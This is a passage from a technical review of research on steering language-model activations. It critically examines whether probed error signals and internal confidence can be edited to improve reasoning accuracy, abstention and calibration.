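Some edits may fail for reasons unrelated to curvature. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more concepts than that, their directions must overlap, and steering one will disturb others. They argue that the outcome depends on which other concepts are present in the input, so the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on the next. The direction of an edit can also matter as much as its size. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi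 and colleagues (2026) traced much of the erratic output in their tests to a part of the steering vector that makes up only 1–5% of its squared length.

### Returning an edited activation to the manifold

Most concepts have no labelled curve to follow. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead trained a second network on one billion activations, without concept labels, to learn what natural activations look like in general. This network, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It turns random noise into realistic activations.

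To correct an edited activation z, they first rescale it, then blend it with random noise ε:

z′ = (1 − t)z + tε

At the setting used, t = 0.5, half of the blend is noise, which GLP removes in 20 steps. Because GLP has learned to produce only realistic activations, the result should lie closer to the manifold, while the other half of the blend should preserve the intended meaning. A larger t allows more correction but keeps less of the edit.

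In one example, steering Llama 8B towards scientific testing methods made it repeat "the determination of the method for" over and over. With GLP's correction, it wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods. In larger tests of sentiment, personality traits and 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, Luo and colleagues also found that the corrected text was more fluent at a given strength of effect. This is decent evidence that leaving the manifold caused some of the original incoherence, since the correction had no information about the target concept.

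GLP only approximates the manifold. For Llama 8B, the measured distance between its generated activations and real ones was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. GLP also processes each token's activation separately, so it could not detect an activation that is realistic in itself but belongs at a different token.

Fluent text does not show that an edit has changed a representation the model normally uses. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, edits that reached the right answer through a planted pathway often lay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, so moving an activation back towards the natural manifold would not necessarily expose these edits. To support a causal claim, a researcher has to test what later layers do with the edited value, for example by clamping those layers' activity or by changing the next operation, as Shih and colleagues did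 in their move-swap control.

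## Can a model's internal error signal be used to correct its reasoning?

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using a model's internal error signal to get more right answers, and none helped much. There are at least three possible explanations for this result:

- the signal is only a correlate, such as the difficulty of the problem, and the model doesn't use it to reach the answer;
- the signal is entangled with information that the model needs, so an edit spoils some solutions while it fixes others;
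- the intervention was too weak or badly aimed, because it used the wrong direction, layer, token or strength.

Later experiments on medicine, arithmetic and programming support different explanations in different cases, and a few edits have raised accuracy.

### How well the probe detects errors

Yuan and colleagues had models write numbered solutions to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token of each solution, using 100 problems, to predict whether the answer was wrong. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

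Cross-validated AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some were lower on new problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.72. Probes trained on mathematics were close to chance on school science questions, at 0.54 to 0.55, so there may be no single error direction that works across subjects.

On the 89 solutions used for the comparison, the AUROC was 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 at the last token, so the signal was almost as strong after one step as at the end. The earlier figure of 0.95 was not calculated on these 89 solutions alone, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.95 doesn't show that the signal grows as the model works.

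Yuan and colleagues also trained a classifier on word frequencies in the text of the first step. It reached only 0.59, and they interpret the gap as evidence that the model conceals errors it has detected. However, word frequencies are a weak baseline because they can't reveal whether a calculation is right. In one of their examples, the model finds a farmer's weekly milk yield by multiplying the daily yield by 30 instead of 7. The probe flagged this solution, but anyone reading the text would also see the error. A language model that checked the text would be a fairer comparison.

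A more serious concern is that the probe may partly detect hard problems rather than faulty reasoning. To test this, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B produced both kinds for 18 problems. The mean error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65. The same conversion gives about 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B, which had the largest and smallest differences of the four models in this comparison. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than correct ones, though only 14 problems had both.

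The probe therefore detects something about the individual solution in some models, but much of its accuracy seems to come from differences between problems. This matters for the interventions because changing how a model represents a problem's difficulty wouldn't make the problem easier.

### Choosing and revising solutions

Two of the four attempts did not change the model's activations. In one, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and Yuan and colleagues kept the one to which the probe gave the lowest error score. With 12 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right on 88% of problems, so a perfect choice would have scored 88%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice, at 70% compared with 72%.

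A probe that is poor at ranking solutions to the same problem would give this result, even if its AUROC across different problems were high. The failure provides little evidence about causality because nobody edited the signal.

In the other attempt, the researchers asked each model to review its solution and correct any errors. Asking every time lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in both models. Asking only when the solution was wrong, as a perfect error detector would allow, raised it by just 1 point, because the models could rarely fix a mistake when asked to. This result reflects the models' limited ability to revise, so it doesn't show what the error signal does inside the model.

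### Steering away from the error direction

Yuan and colleagues then edited the activations directly. They scaled the probe's weights to length 1 to get a direction ŵ, and steered with the formula

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Taking the component of each side along ŵ gives

h′·ŵ = (1 − α)(h·ŵ)

Suppose this component averages 5 for correct solutions and 7 for wrong ones. With α = 1, both become 0. With α = 8, they become −35 and −49. Values of α above 1 reverse the signal rather than removing more of it, and α = 8 also makes it seven times as large. Setting α to 2/7 would move the wrong solutions to 5 but the correct ones to about 3.6, because the formula's target is zero, whatever value correct solutions normally have.

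| α | Component along ŵ is multiplied by | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | −1 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | −4 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | −7 | 47% | 64% |

Accuracy hardly moved even when the edit reversed the component and made it four times as large. This is decent evidence that the chosen direction has little influence on the answer, but it may not be the direction the probe used. The researchers trained the probe on standardised activations, in which each number is rescaled to have the same standard deviation. To apply the probe to ordinary activations, they would need to divide each weight by the original standard deviation of its number, but the code printed in the paper skips this step. For example, if two numbers have standard deviations of 10 and 1 and the probe weights them equally, the correct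 direction is (0.1, 1), but the printed code would use (1, 1), which is 39° away. The printed code is simplified, so the full experiment may have included the correction.

The probe was also trained on the end of finished solutions, but the steering was applied while the model was still writing. The direction that best detects a property can be a poor one for steering it, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness.

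The prediction also has a problem. If later layers did use an error signal to start checking the work, removing it would make the model check less, so accuracy should fall, not rise. A signal could therefore be causal and still fail this test.

### Patching correct solutions into wrong ones

The last attempt, which Yuan and colleagues regard as their strongest evidence, used problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. They blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt:

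h′ = (1 − α)h(wrong) + αh(correct)

| Edit | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

They conclude that the activations from correct solutions are incompatible with the surrounding computation. But the half-and-half blend did much more damage than full replacement in both models, and full replacement left the 7B model's accuracy unchanged. If incompatibility were the whole explanation, full replacement should have done the most damage. The blend probably did much of its damage by pushing the activations off-manifold, which would happen whether or not the error signal is causal.

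The paper also doesn't describe how the researchers matched the tokens of the two solutions. If the tokens were poorly matched, patching could ruin a solution even if the model relied heavily on the error signal.

Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the sample is too small to tell whether the error signal is causal. Based on the reported percentages, the test sets could be as small as 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. With 15 problems, the gain would be two more correct answers.

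Yuan and colleagues did not edit any facts for comparison. They base their contrast with stored facts on work by Meng and colleagues, who changed weights and searched for a separate vector to produce each new answer. An error probe supplies only one general direction, with no information about the right answer. Yuan and colleagues' results show that this direction did not help correct solutions in the ways they tried. The results don't rule out that the model uses an error signal, and they don't show that facts would have survived the same edits better.

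### Other ways of finding a correctness direction

If a poor choice of direction explains these failures, a wider search should find a better one. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran such a search on a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to test at every layer and component. They trained it from scratch on ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target.

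With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end. Multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 gives 425. The model writes out each move, and writes a special BACK token when it returns to an earlier position. The researchers could therefore label each position by whether the target was still reachable, and the whole attempt by its final answer.

A probe predicted the final outcome with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of an attempt. Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors from the probe's weights, from the difference in means, and by gradient descent to make correct final answers more likely. They tested the vectors at the model's attention heads on 256 problems. The model normally solves 71% of problems, so about 74 of these needed fixing, but no setting fixed more than five. The difference in means fixed five answers and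 spoiled four that had been correct, and the vector from gradient descent fixed five and spoiled three. The vector from the probe's weights, applied to all 22 available heads, fixed three and spoiled seven.

Steering at other components and reversing the direction didn't help, and more frequent steering mainly spoiled more answers. The edits changed the length of the attempts and how often the model went back, but not in a consistent way.

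Even gradient descent found no vector that worked reliably, so a poor choice of vector is a less likely explanation for the failure. The results fit the idea that the correctness signal correlates with correct reasoning without causing it. However, the researchers compared edit strengths on only 16 validation problems per setting. A single vector also can't specify which numbers to combine in each puzzle, so a more flexible edit might still work.

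Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found some benefit from using several directions at once. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, made one step false, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the planted error, explicitly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. A probe at layer 28 detected the third outcome with 86% accuracy.

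They then steered the model at layer 21. Steering along any single direction changed the category of at most 5% of the cases that had followed the error. Steering along eight directions taken from a probe, at the strongest setting, changed the category of 14 of 57 (about 25%). By their definitions, the model reaches the correct answer in both of the other categories, so these changes should be real corrections.

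This is evidence that a single direction can be too weak, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 37%, and the 14 changes were the best result from a search over many settings. Automatic scoring also caused some mistakes. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, human annotators checked a small sample of cases labelled as following the planted error and judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of them. Some of the 14 changes could therefore reflect how the model formatted its answer. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and a model may represent those differently from its own.

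### Error directions that affect working solutions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. The model has the necessary knowledge, so these errors should be good candidates for correction. A probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

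Liu tried 29 settings of fixed linear steering, including difference-in-means directions, probe directions, edits at several layers and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main targeted method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The edits still changed 38–56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. Steering along a general direction from wrong to correct answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

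Erasing the error direction at layer 16 corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct answers wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing each of ten random directions instead raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. Liu gives two explanations that fit the results equally well. The error signal may share a direction with information the task requires, or the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. Either would mean that the direction is not merely correlated with errors. But a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation, so erasing it also changes the activation less. A control that changed the activations by the same amount would make the evidence stronger.

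Liu got better results with a more flexible edit, training a small non-linear network on correct and wrong solutions to adjust each activation. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong (8% of all answers), for a net gain of 2.8 points. This suggests that the two kinds of information are only partly entangled and that a fixed vector is too crude to separate them. However, this is one modest success after many failures.

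Simply reading the signal was more useful. When the probe chose among ten attempts, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, compared with 7.4 for a majority vote. When the model answered only the 60% of questions that a probe rated most reliable, its accuracy on those questions rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Selection using an error signal can therefore work, although it failed in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

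In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for similar signals in diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text. These models can still change many parts of a program while they work, so an error signal could in principle appear in time to be useful. In all six models, probes distinguished programs that passed their tests from ones that failed, with peak AUROCs between about 0.68 and 0.82.

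In a further test on DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, almost the same as the 0.838 from a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. Only 19 problems contributed to this comparison, but it raises the possibility that the probe mostly detects the model's confidence.

The researchers also steered DiffuCoder-7B along the difference between the means for passing and failing programs.

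| Steering | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Steering towards failing did much more damage than random steering, so the direction clearly affects the code. But steering towards passing didn't repair anything. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single pass-or-fail signal is too coarse to guide repairs. A failing program may need a different boundary condition, a missing line or a new algorithm, and an average over all failures doesn't specify which. A follow-up with 30 tasks is consistent with this explanation. The model solved 15 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards passing and five when steered towards failing. With a vector optimised to make reference solutions more likely, it also solved only five, and nine of its programs compiled, compared with 26 without steering.

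These results favour entanglement over a mere correlate. They also suggest a simpler difficulty, that a signal could affect the code but contain too little information to fix it, because many different edits can break a program while repairing it usually requires a specific change.

### Removing a wrong minus sign

Some errors consist of a single change. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) collected solutions in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and intervened only at that token.

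In every model, the layers that contributed most to the written sign were mostly in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a direction found there that favoured a minus sign changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in the held-out cases on integration by parts in Llama-3.3-70B. Across all models and both tasks, subtracting a random direction of the same size changed only one of 923.

However, the edit also changed correct minus signs. In Llama, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants and all 24 on integration by parts, but none of the 72 correct plus signs tested on determinants. The direction represents "minus" and doesn't distinguish correct minus signs from wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues had edited an intermediate value, and the correction worked because they already knew which signs were mistakes.

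A second experiment replaced the activation just before the sign with an average of activations from other solutions. Averages from correct solutions repaired almost no errors, but averages from solutions with errors spoiled correct answers in some models, including 79 of 107 in Mistral-Small. The diffusion models showed a similar asymmetry, and both results show that activations can have influence even when editing them fails to repair errors.

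Phi-4 is the best example of an intervention that was too weak. It chose its signs as late as the other models did, yet the same edit changed only 6 of 173 minus errors on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration by parts. About 15 layers contributed to its choice, and on determinants the written sign's token score was typically 17.8 higher than the other sign's. Adjusting the edit's strength for each case still changed only about half of the signs. These failures don't show that Phi-4 doesn't use its representation of the sign, since the sign is what it writes. Likewise, a failed edit to a less visible signal isn't enough to conclude that a model doesn't use that signal.

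The researchers fixed their predictions before examining the held-out cases, and 23 of the 29 they scored were correct, including the prediction that Phi-4 would resist editing. Like Hase and colleagues' work on facts, the study shows that finding where a model makes a choice is not enough to predict whether an edit there will work.

### Edits that raised accuracy

The largest reported gains come from *COMPASS*, by Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026). They told three models to answer mathematics questions without explanation and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean output on questions the model then answered correctly and its mean output on those it got wrong.

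They then chose heads whose direction could influence the first word of the answer. Let θ be a head's direction, scaled to length 1, and σ the spread of its activations along θ. The matrix W_O converts the head's output into a change in the residual stream, and W_U is the unembedding. The score for each head is

s = (p₊ − p₋) · W_U W_O σθ

where p₊ and p₋ list how often each token begins a correct or a wrong answer. Suppose "To" begins 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a dollar sign the reverse. A head that raises the score of "To" by 2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 1 gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. A head that raises both by 2 gets zero.

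Steering the eight best heads in the last few layers greatly improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Direct answer | Steered | Asked to reason in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

Good controls show that a correctness direction can causally affect accuracy, and that it matters where the direction is applied. On the harder MATH-500 problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering random heads in the same layers gave 41.1% and using random directions gave 39.7%. Reversing the direction on GSM8K lowered Llama's accuracy to 46.8%.

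But the edit doesn't correct faulty reasoning. Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", because the model had started to work through the problem despite the instruction. Steering made it do this more often, and Llama's average answer grew from 93 to 143 tokens. The direction separates correct from wrong answers largely because it separates answers the model worked out from guesses. Asking Llama and Qwen for the steps gives about the same benefit. Dutta and colleagues found a way to make models work through problems more often, not a signal that a particular step is wrong.

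Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, come closer to correcting errors as they occur. They sampled correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and computed the difference between their average activations at each attention head. This comparison removes much of the effect of difficulty. The main directions of these differences, across many problems, form an error subspace, represented by a matrix B. While the model writes, the method monitors one to three heads. If a head's activation a moves unusually far into the error subspace, the method changes it to

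a′ = a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

where μ is the average over correct solutions. In the earlier example, with averages of 5 for correct solutions and 7 for wrong ones, setting α = 1 moves an activation from 7 to 5 and leaves one at 5 unchanged. Yuan and colleagues' formula would have moved both to 0.

On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.4% to 64.8% in a small Gemma 4 model. In both models, it also rose by 0.7 to 4.4 points on another mathematics benchmark and two programming benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that an edit based on an error signal can improve reasoning, and it suggests that some earlier failures came from poorly targeted interventions.

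The evidence is still limited. On MATH-500, the confidence intervals for Gemma with and without steering overlap, and a fixed steering method with no error detection did almost as well, at 64.6%. Llama's 53.0% on the same benchmark was the best result from six settings, although the lowest, 49.2%, was also above the unsteered score. Li and colleagues compared their method with other steering and decoding methods, but removing a random subspace of the same size would have tested more directly whether the error directions themselves matter.

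Smaller pushes can also help or harm depending on the task. *SelectTTRL* (2026), a paper on a method for choosing training problems, reports that a moderate push towards correctness raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 33.3%, equivalent to one more question. Doubling the strength made performance worse, and steering was less helpful overall on MATH-500.

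Researchers can also use an error signal to decide when to apply a different edit. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong. Its method therefore uses activations from the prompt to predict whether the model will fail, and steers only if failure seems likely. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME problems. The error signal doesn't have to be causal, because the predictor only has to identify questions on which steering is likely to do more good than harm.

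## Does changing a model's internal confidence change what it does?

Confidence is easier to test than an error signal because its expected effect doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. A model that is less confident in an answer should more often decline to give it. The outcome of editing confidence depends on what the researcher edits, since "confidence" refers to at least four different things.

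### Four things called confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney".

- The token probability is the probability that the model assigns to "Sydney" just before it outputs the word.
- Semantic uncertainty is the spread of meanings across repeated answers to the same question.
- An internal estimate of being right is activity from which a probe can predict whether the answer is correct.
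- Stated confidence is what the model's text conveys, through a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "I think".

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measure semantic uncertainty by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and computing the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If five of ten answers say Sydney, three Canberra and two Melbourne, H is about 1.03. If all ten say Sydney in different words, H is 0, even though each wording may be improbable.

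*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a case in which two of these measures conflict. A model may answer A with 100% confidence and then, when asked the same question again, answer B with 95% confidence. Its stated confidence is high both times, but its semantic uncertainty is also high.

### Confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions in a four-phase experiment.

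1. In phase 1, the model had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice and then, in a separate run, asked it to rate that choice on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did.
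3. In phase 3, the researchers steered one of the models while it chose among the five options.
4. In phase 4, they told the model to abstain if its confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

Raw token probabilities tend to be too extreme, so the researchers divided the token scores by a constant before applying softmax. For GPT-4o, the constant was 4.1. In the earlier example with scores of 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Lyon", dividing by 4.1 would change the probabilities from 88% and 12% to 62% and 38%.

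In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the ones it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The adjusted probability C from phase 1 predicted when it would abstain:

P(abstain) = σ(2.75 − 4.87C)

This gives a 69% chance of abstaining when C is 0.4 and 24% when C is 0.8. In a larger statistical model that also included the question's difficulty, its wording and how easily Wikipedia articles on it could be found, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor. C came from a run with no option to abstain, so it can't simply reflect a preference for abstaining.

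In Phase 4, GPT-4o responded to both the threshold and its own confidence, but it didn't apply the rule literally. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers had to choose the most effective of 20 rewordings.

These results show that confidence predicts abstention. To test whether it causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. On a separate set of questions, they computed a margin for each one:

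m = highest probability of any answer − probability of abstaining

They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the comparison would reflect confidence rather than accuracy. They then took 25 of the 75 questions with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest, balancing the positions of the chosen answers. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. They scaled it to 3% of the typical length of an activation and multiplied it by up to 2, so even the strongest push was only 6% of that length.

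On 500 new questions, the model abstained about 28% of the time without steering. Averaged across layers 30 to 40, it abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes. Correct answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%, so about half of the extra answers were right. One would expect roughly this result if the edit made the model answer questions it was less likely to get right, without changing the answers themselves. Gemma scored 55.1% in phase 1, when it had to answer every question.

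### Does the vector represent confidence or the choice to abstain?

The margin includes the probability of abstaining (option 5), so a vector built from it may partly encode the choice to abstain. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model was close to abstaining. Some of the vector's effect could come from pushing the model towards or away from abstaining, regardless of its confidence in the other four options.

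Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They used two such variables:

- the confidence shift, which is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining;
- the policy shift, which is the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence.

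Each unit of steering strength raised the confidence shift by 0.11, and each unit of confidence shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an effect through confidence of −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The change in the decision rule (the policy shift) accounted for another 26.2%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by redistributing confidence and, to a lesser extent, by changing the decision rule.

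The first figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The confidence shift is the change in the margin between abstaining and the most probable answer, so it is expected to account for most of the change in abstention. It would do so even if the vector acted only on option 5.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by one of the researchers, provides a better test. Models first answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstention. They decided only later whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Steering Gemma 4 31B along a direction specific to stated confidence, taken from the first stage, changed its later decision. That direction is unlikely to encode the choice to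 abstain, because the model had not yet been offered that option.

However, the same experiments raise doubts about what stated confidence measures. Across four models and two sets of questions, Kumaran compared how well each measure predicted abstention with how well it predicted correctness. The ten-step rating's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for abstention than for correctness. For token probability, the difference was usually close to zero or negative.

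The rating could predict abstention better than accuracy even if it were only a noisy estimate of being right. If the model abstained whenever its rating fell below some level, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicted accuracy. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder still predicted the later decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In the two Gemma models, the activation directions that predicted the decision were also nearly perpendicular to those that predicted correctness.

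Changing the state underlying a model's internal confidence changes what the model does, so the state is a good example of a process state that researchers can edit. But this state, which Kumaran calls commit-readiness, seems closer to a tendency to stand by an answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right.

### Adding doubt to a model's words

Ji and colleagues changed how much doubt a model expresses. They defined verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a reader would assign to a claim after seeing the model's answer, and had another language model estimate it. By this measure, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth". They averaged the model's activations for questions that drew very hesitant answers, then subtracted the average for questions that drew very assured ones. Adding the resulting direction made answers more hesitant in three models of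 7 to 8 billion parameters, and subtracting it made them more assured. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

They conclude that a single linear feature governs verbal uncertainty. The results show that steering along one direction is enough to change verbal uncertainty, but other directions might work equally well, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argued.

Verbal and semantic uncertainty were only moderately related. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. Many wrong answers combined high semantic uncertainty with confident wording. To correct this mismatch, Ji and colleagues steered answers that they had detected as likely to be wrong, with a strength of

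α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

where both are on a scale from 0 to 1. They set negative values to zero and capped large ones. An answer with uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.1 gets a push of 0.7, while one with 0.2 and 0.5 gets none, so the method can add doubt but not remove it. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions, before and after steering.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals | Correlation between the two uncertainties |
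|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

The edit made confident errors less common in every model but did not turn them into correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of these errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. About two-thirds of the drop came from answers the model stopped giving, and the rest from answers that remained wrong but became more hesitant.

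On the first set of questions, random vectors also reduced Llama's confident errors, from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the chosen direction. On the other two sets, the chosen direction had more than twice the effect of random vectors. Since the researchers steered only answers they already suspected were wrong, part of the benefit may have come from disturbing those answers, regardless of the direction used.

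### Stated confidence and the likelihood of being right

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared models' stated confidence with an internal estimate of being right. They had models solve each problem 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct solutions from activations at the end of the prompt. A second probe predicted the confidence a model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer (1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular).

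They interpret this as evidence that the model represents its chance of success but does not use that information when it states its confidence. The geometry alone doesn't establish this, because perpendicular directions can carry the same information. In the earlier network with two hidden units, a and b lie along perpendicular axes but always have the same value. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so we would expect unrelated directions to have a cosine close to zero.

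In a further, more persuasive test, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the stated-confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive ability. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. Removing much of one kind of information from a model can therefore leave most of the other intact.

The relation between the two also depends on the prompt. Using difference-in-means directions, Miao and Ungar found a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its chances and then solve the problem. They call this reasoning contamination, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to do both tasks seems to have been enough to lower the cosine.

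To steer stated confidence, they collected the model's ratings for the same questions under 11 instructions, some of which told it to be very cautious. They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. This controls for the question but not for the instruction, so the vector may partly encode an instruction to give low or high numbers.

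The vector still changed the models' confidence ratings. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave a mean confidence of 45.3% without steering. Subtracting the vector, scaled to three-quarters the length of a typical activation, lowered the mean to 18.2%, and adding it raised the mean to 85.8%. A vector built from mathematics problems also changed ratings on general knowledge questions, although the effect in Qwen was only a few percentage points in either direction.

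Miao and Ungar next used the accuracy probe to choose a separate steering strength for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would match its predicted chance of answering correctly. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral.

Using a probe's prediction to steer the model's stated confidence makes its reports much more accurate, but this doesn't change how the model solves problems, because it does that in a separate run. The useful information comes from the probe, so a researcher could show the probe's prediction to the user instead. When the model rated and solved a problem in the same run, stronger steering made its answers less accurate.

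### Directions for correctness

If stated confidence mostly controls reports and refusals, an internal estimate of correctness might have more effect on the answers themselves. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for such an estimate in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

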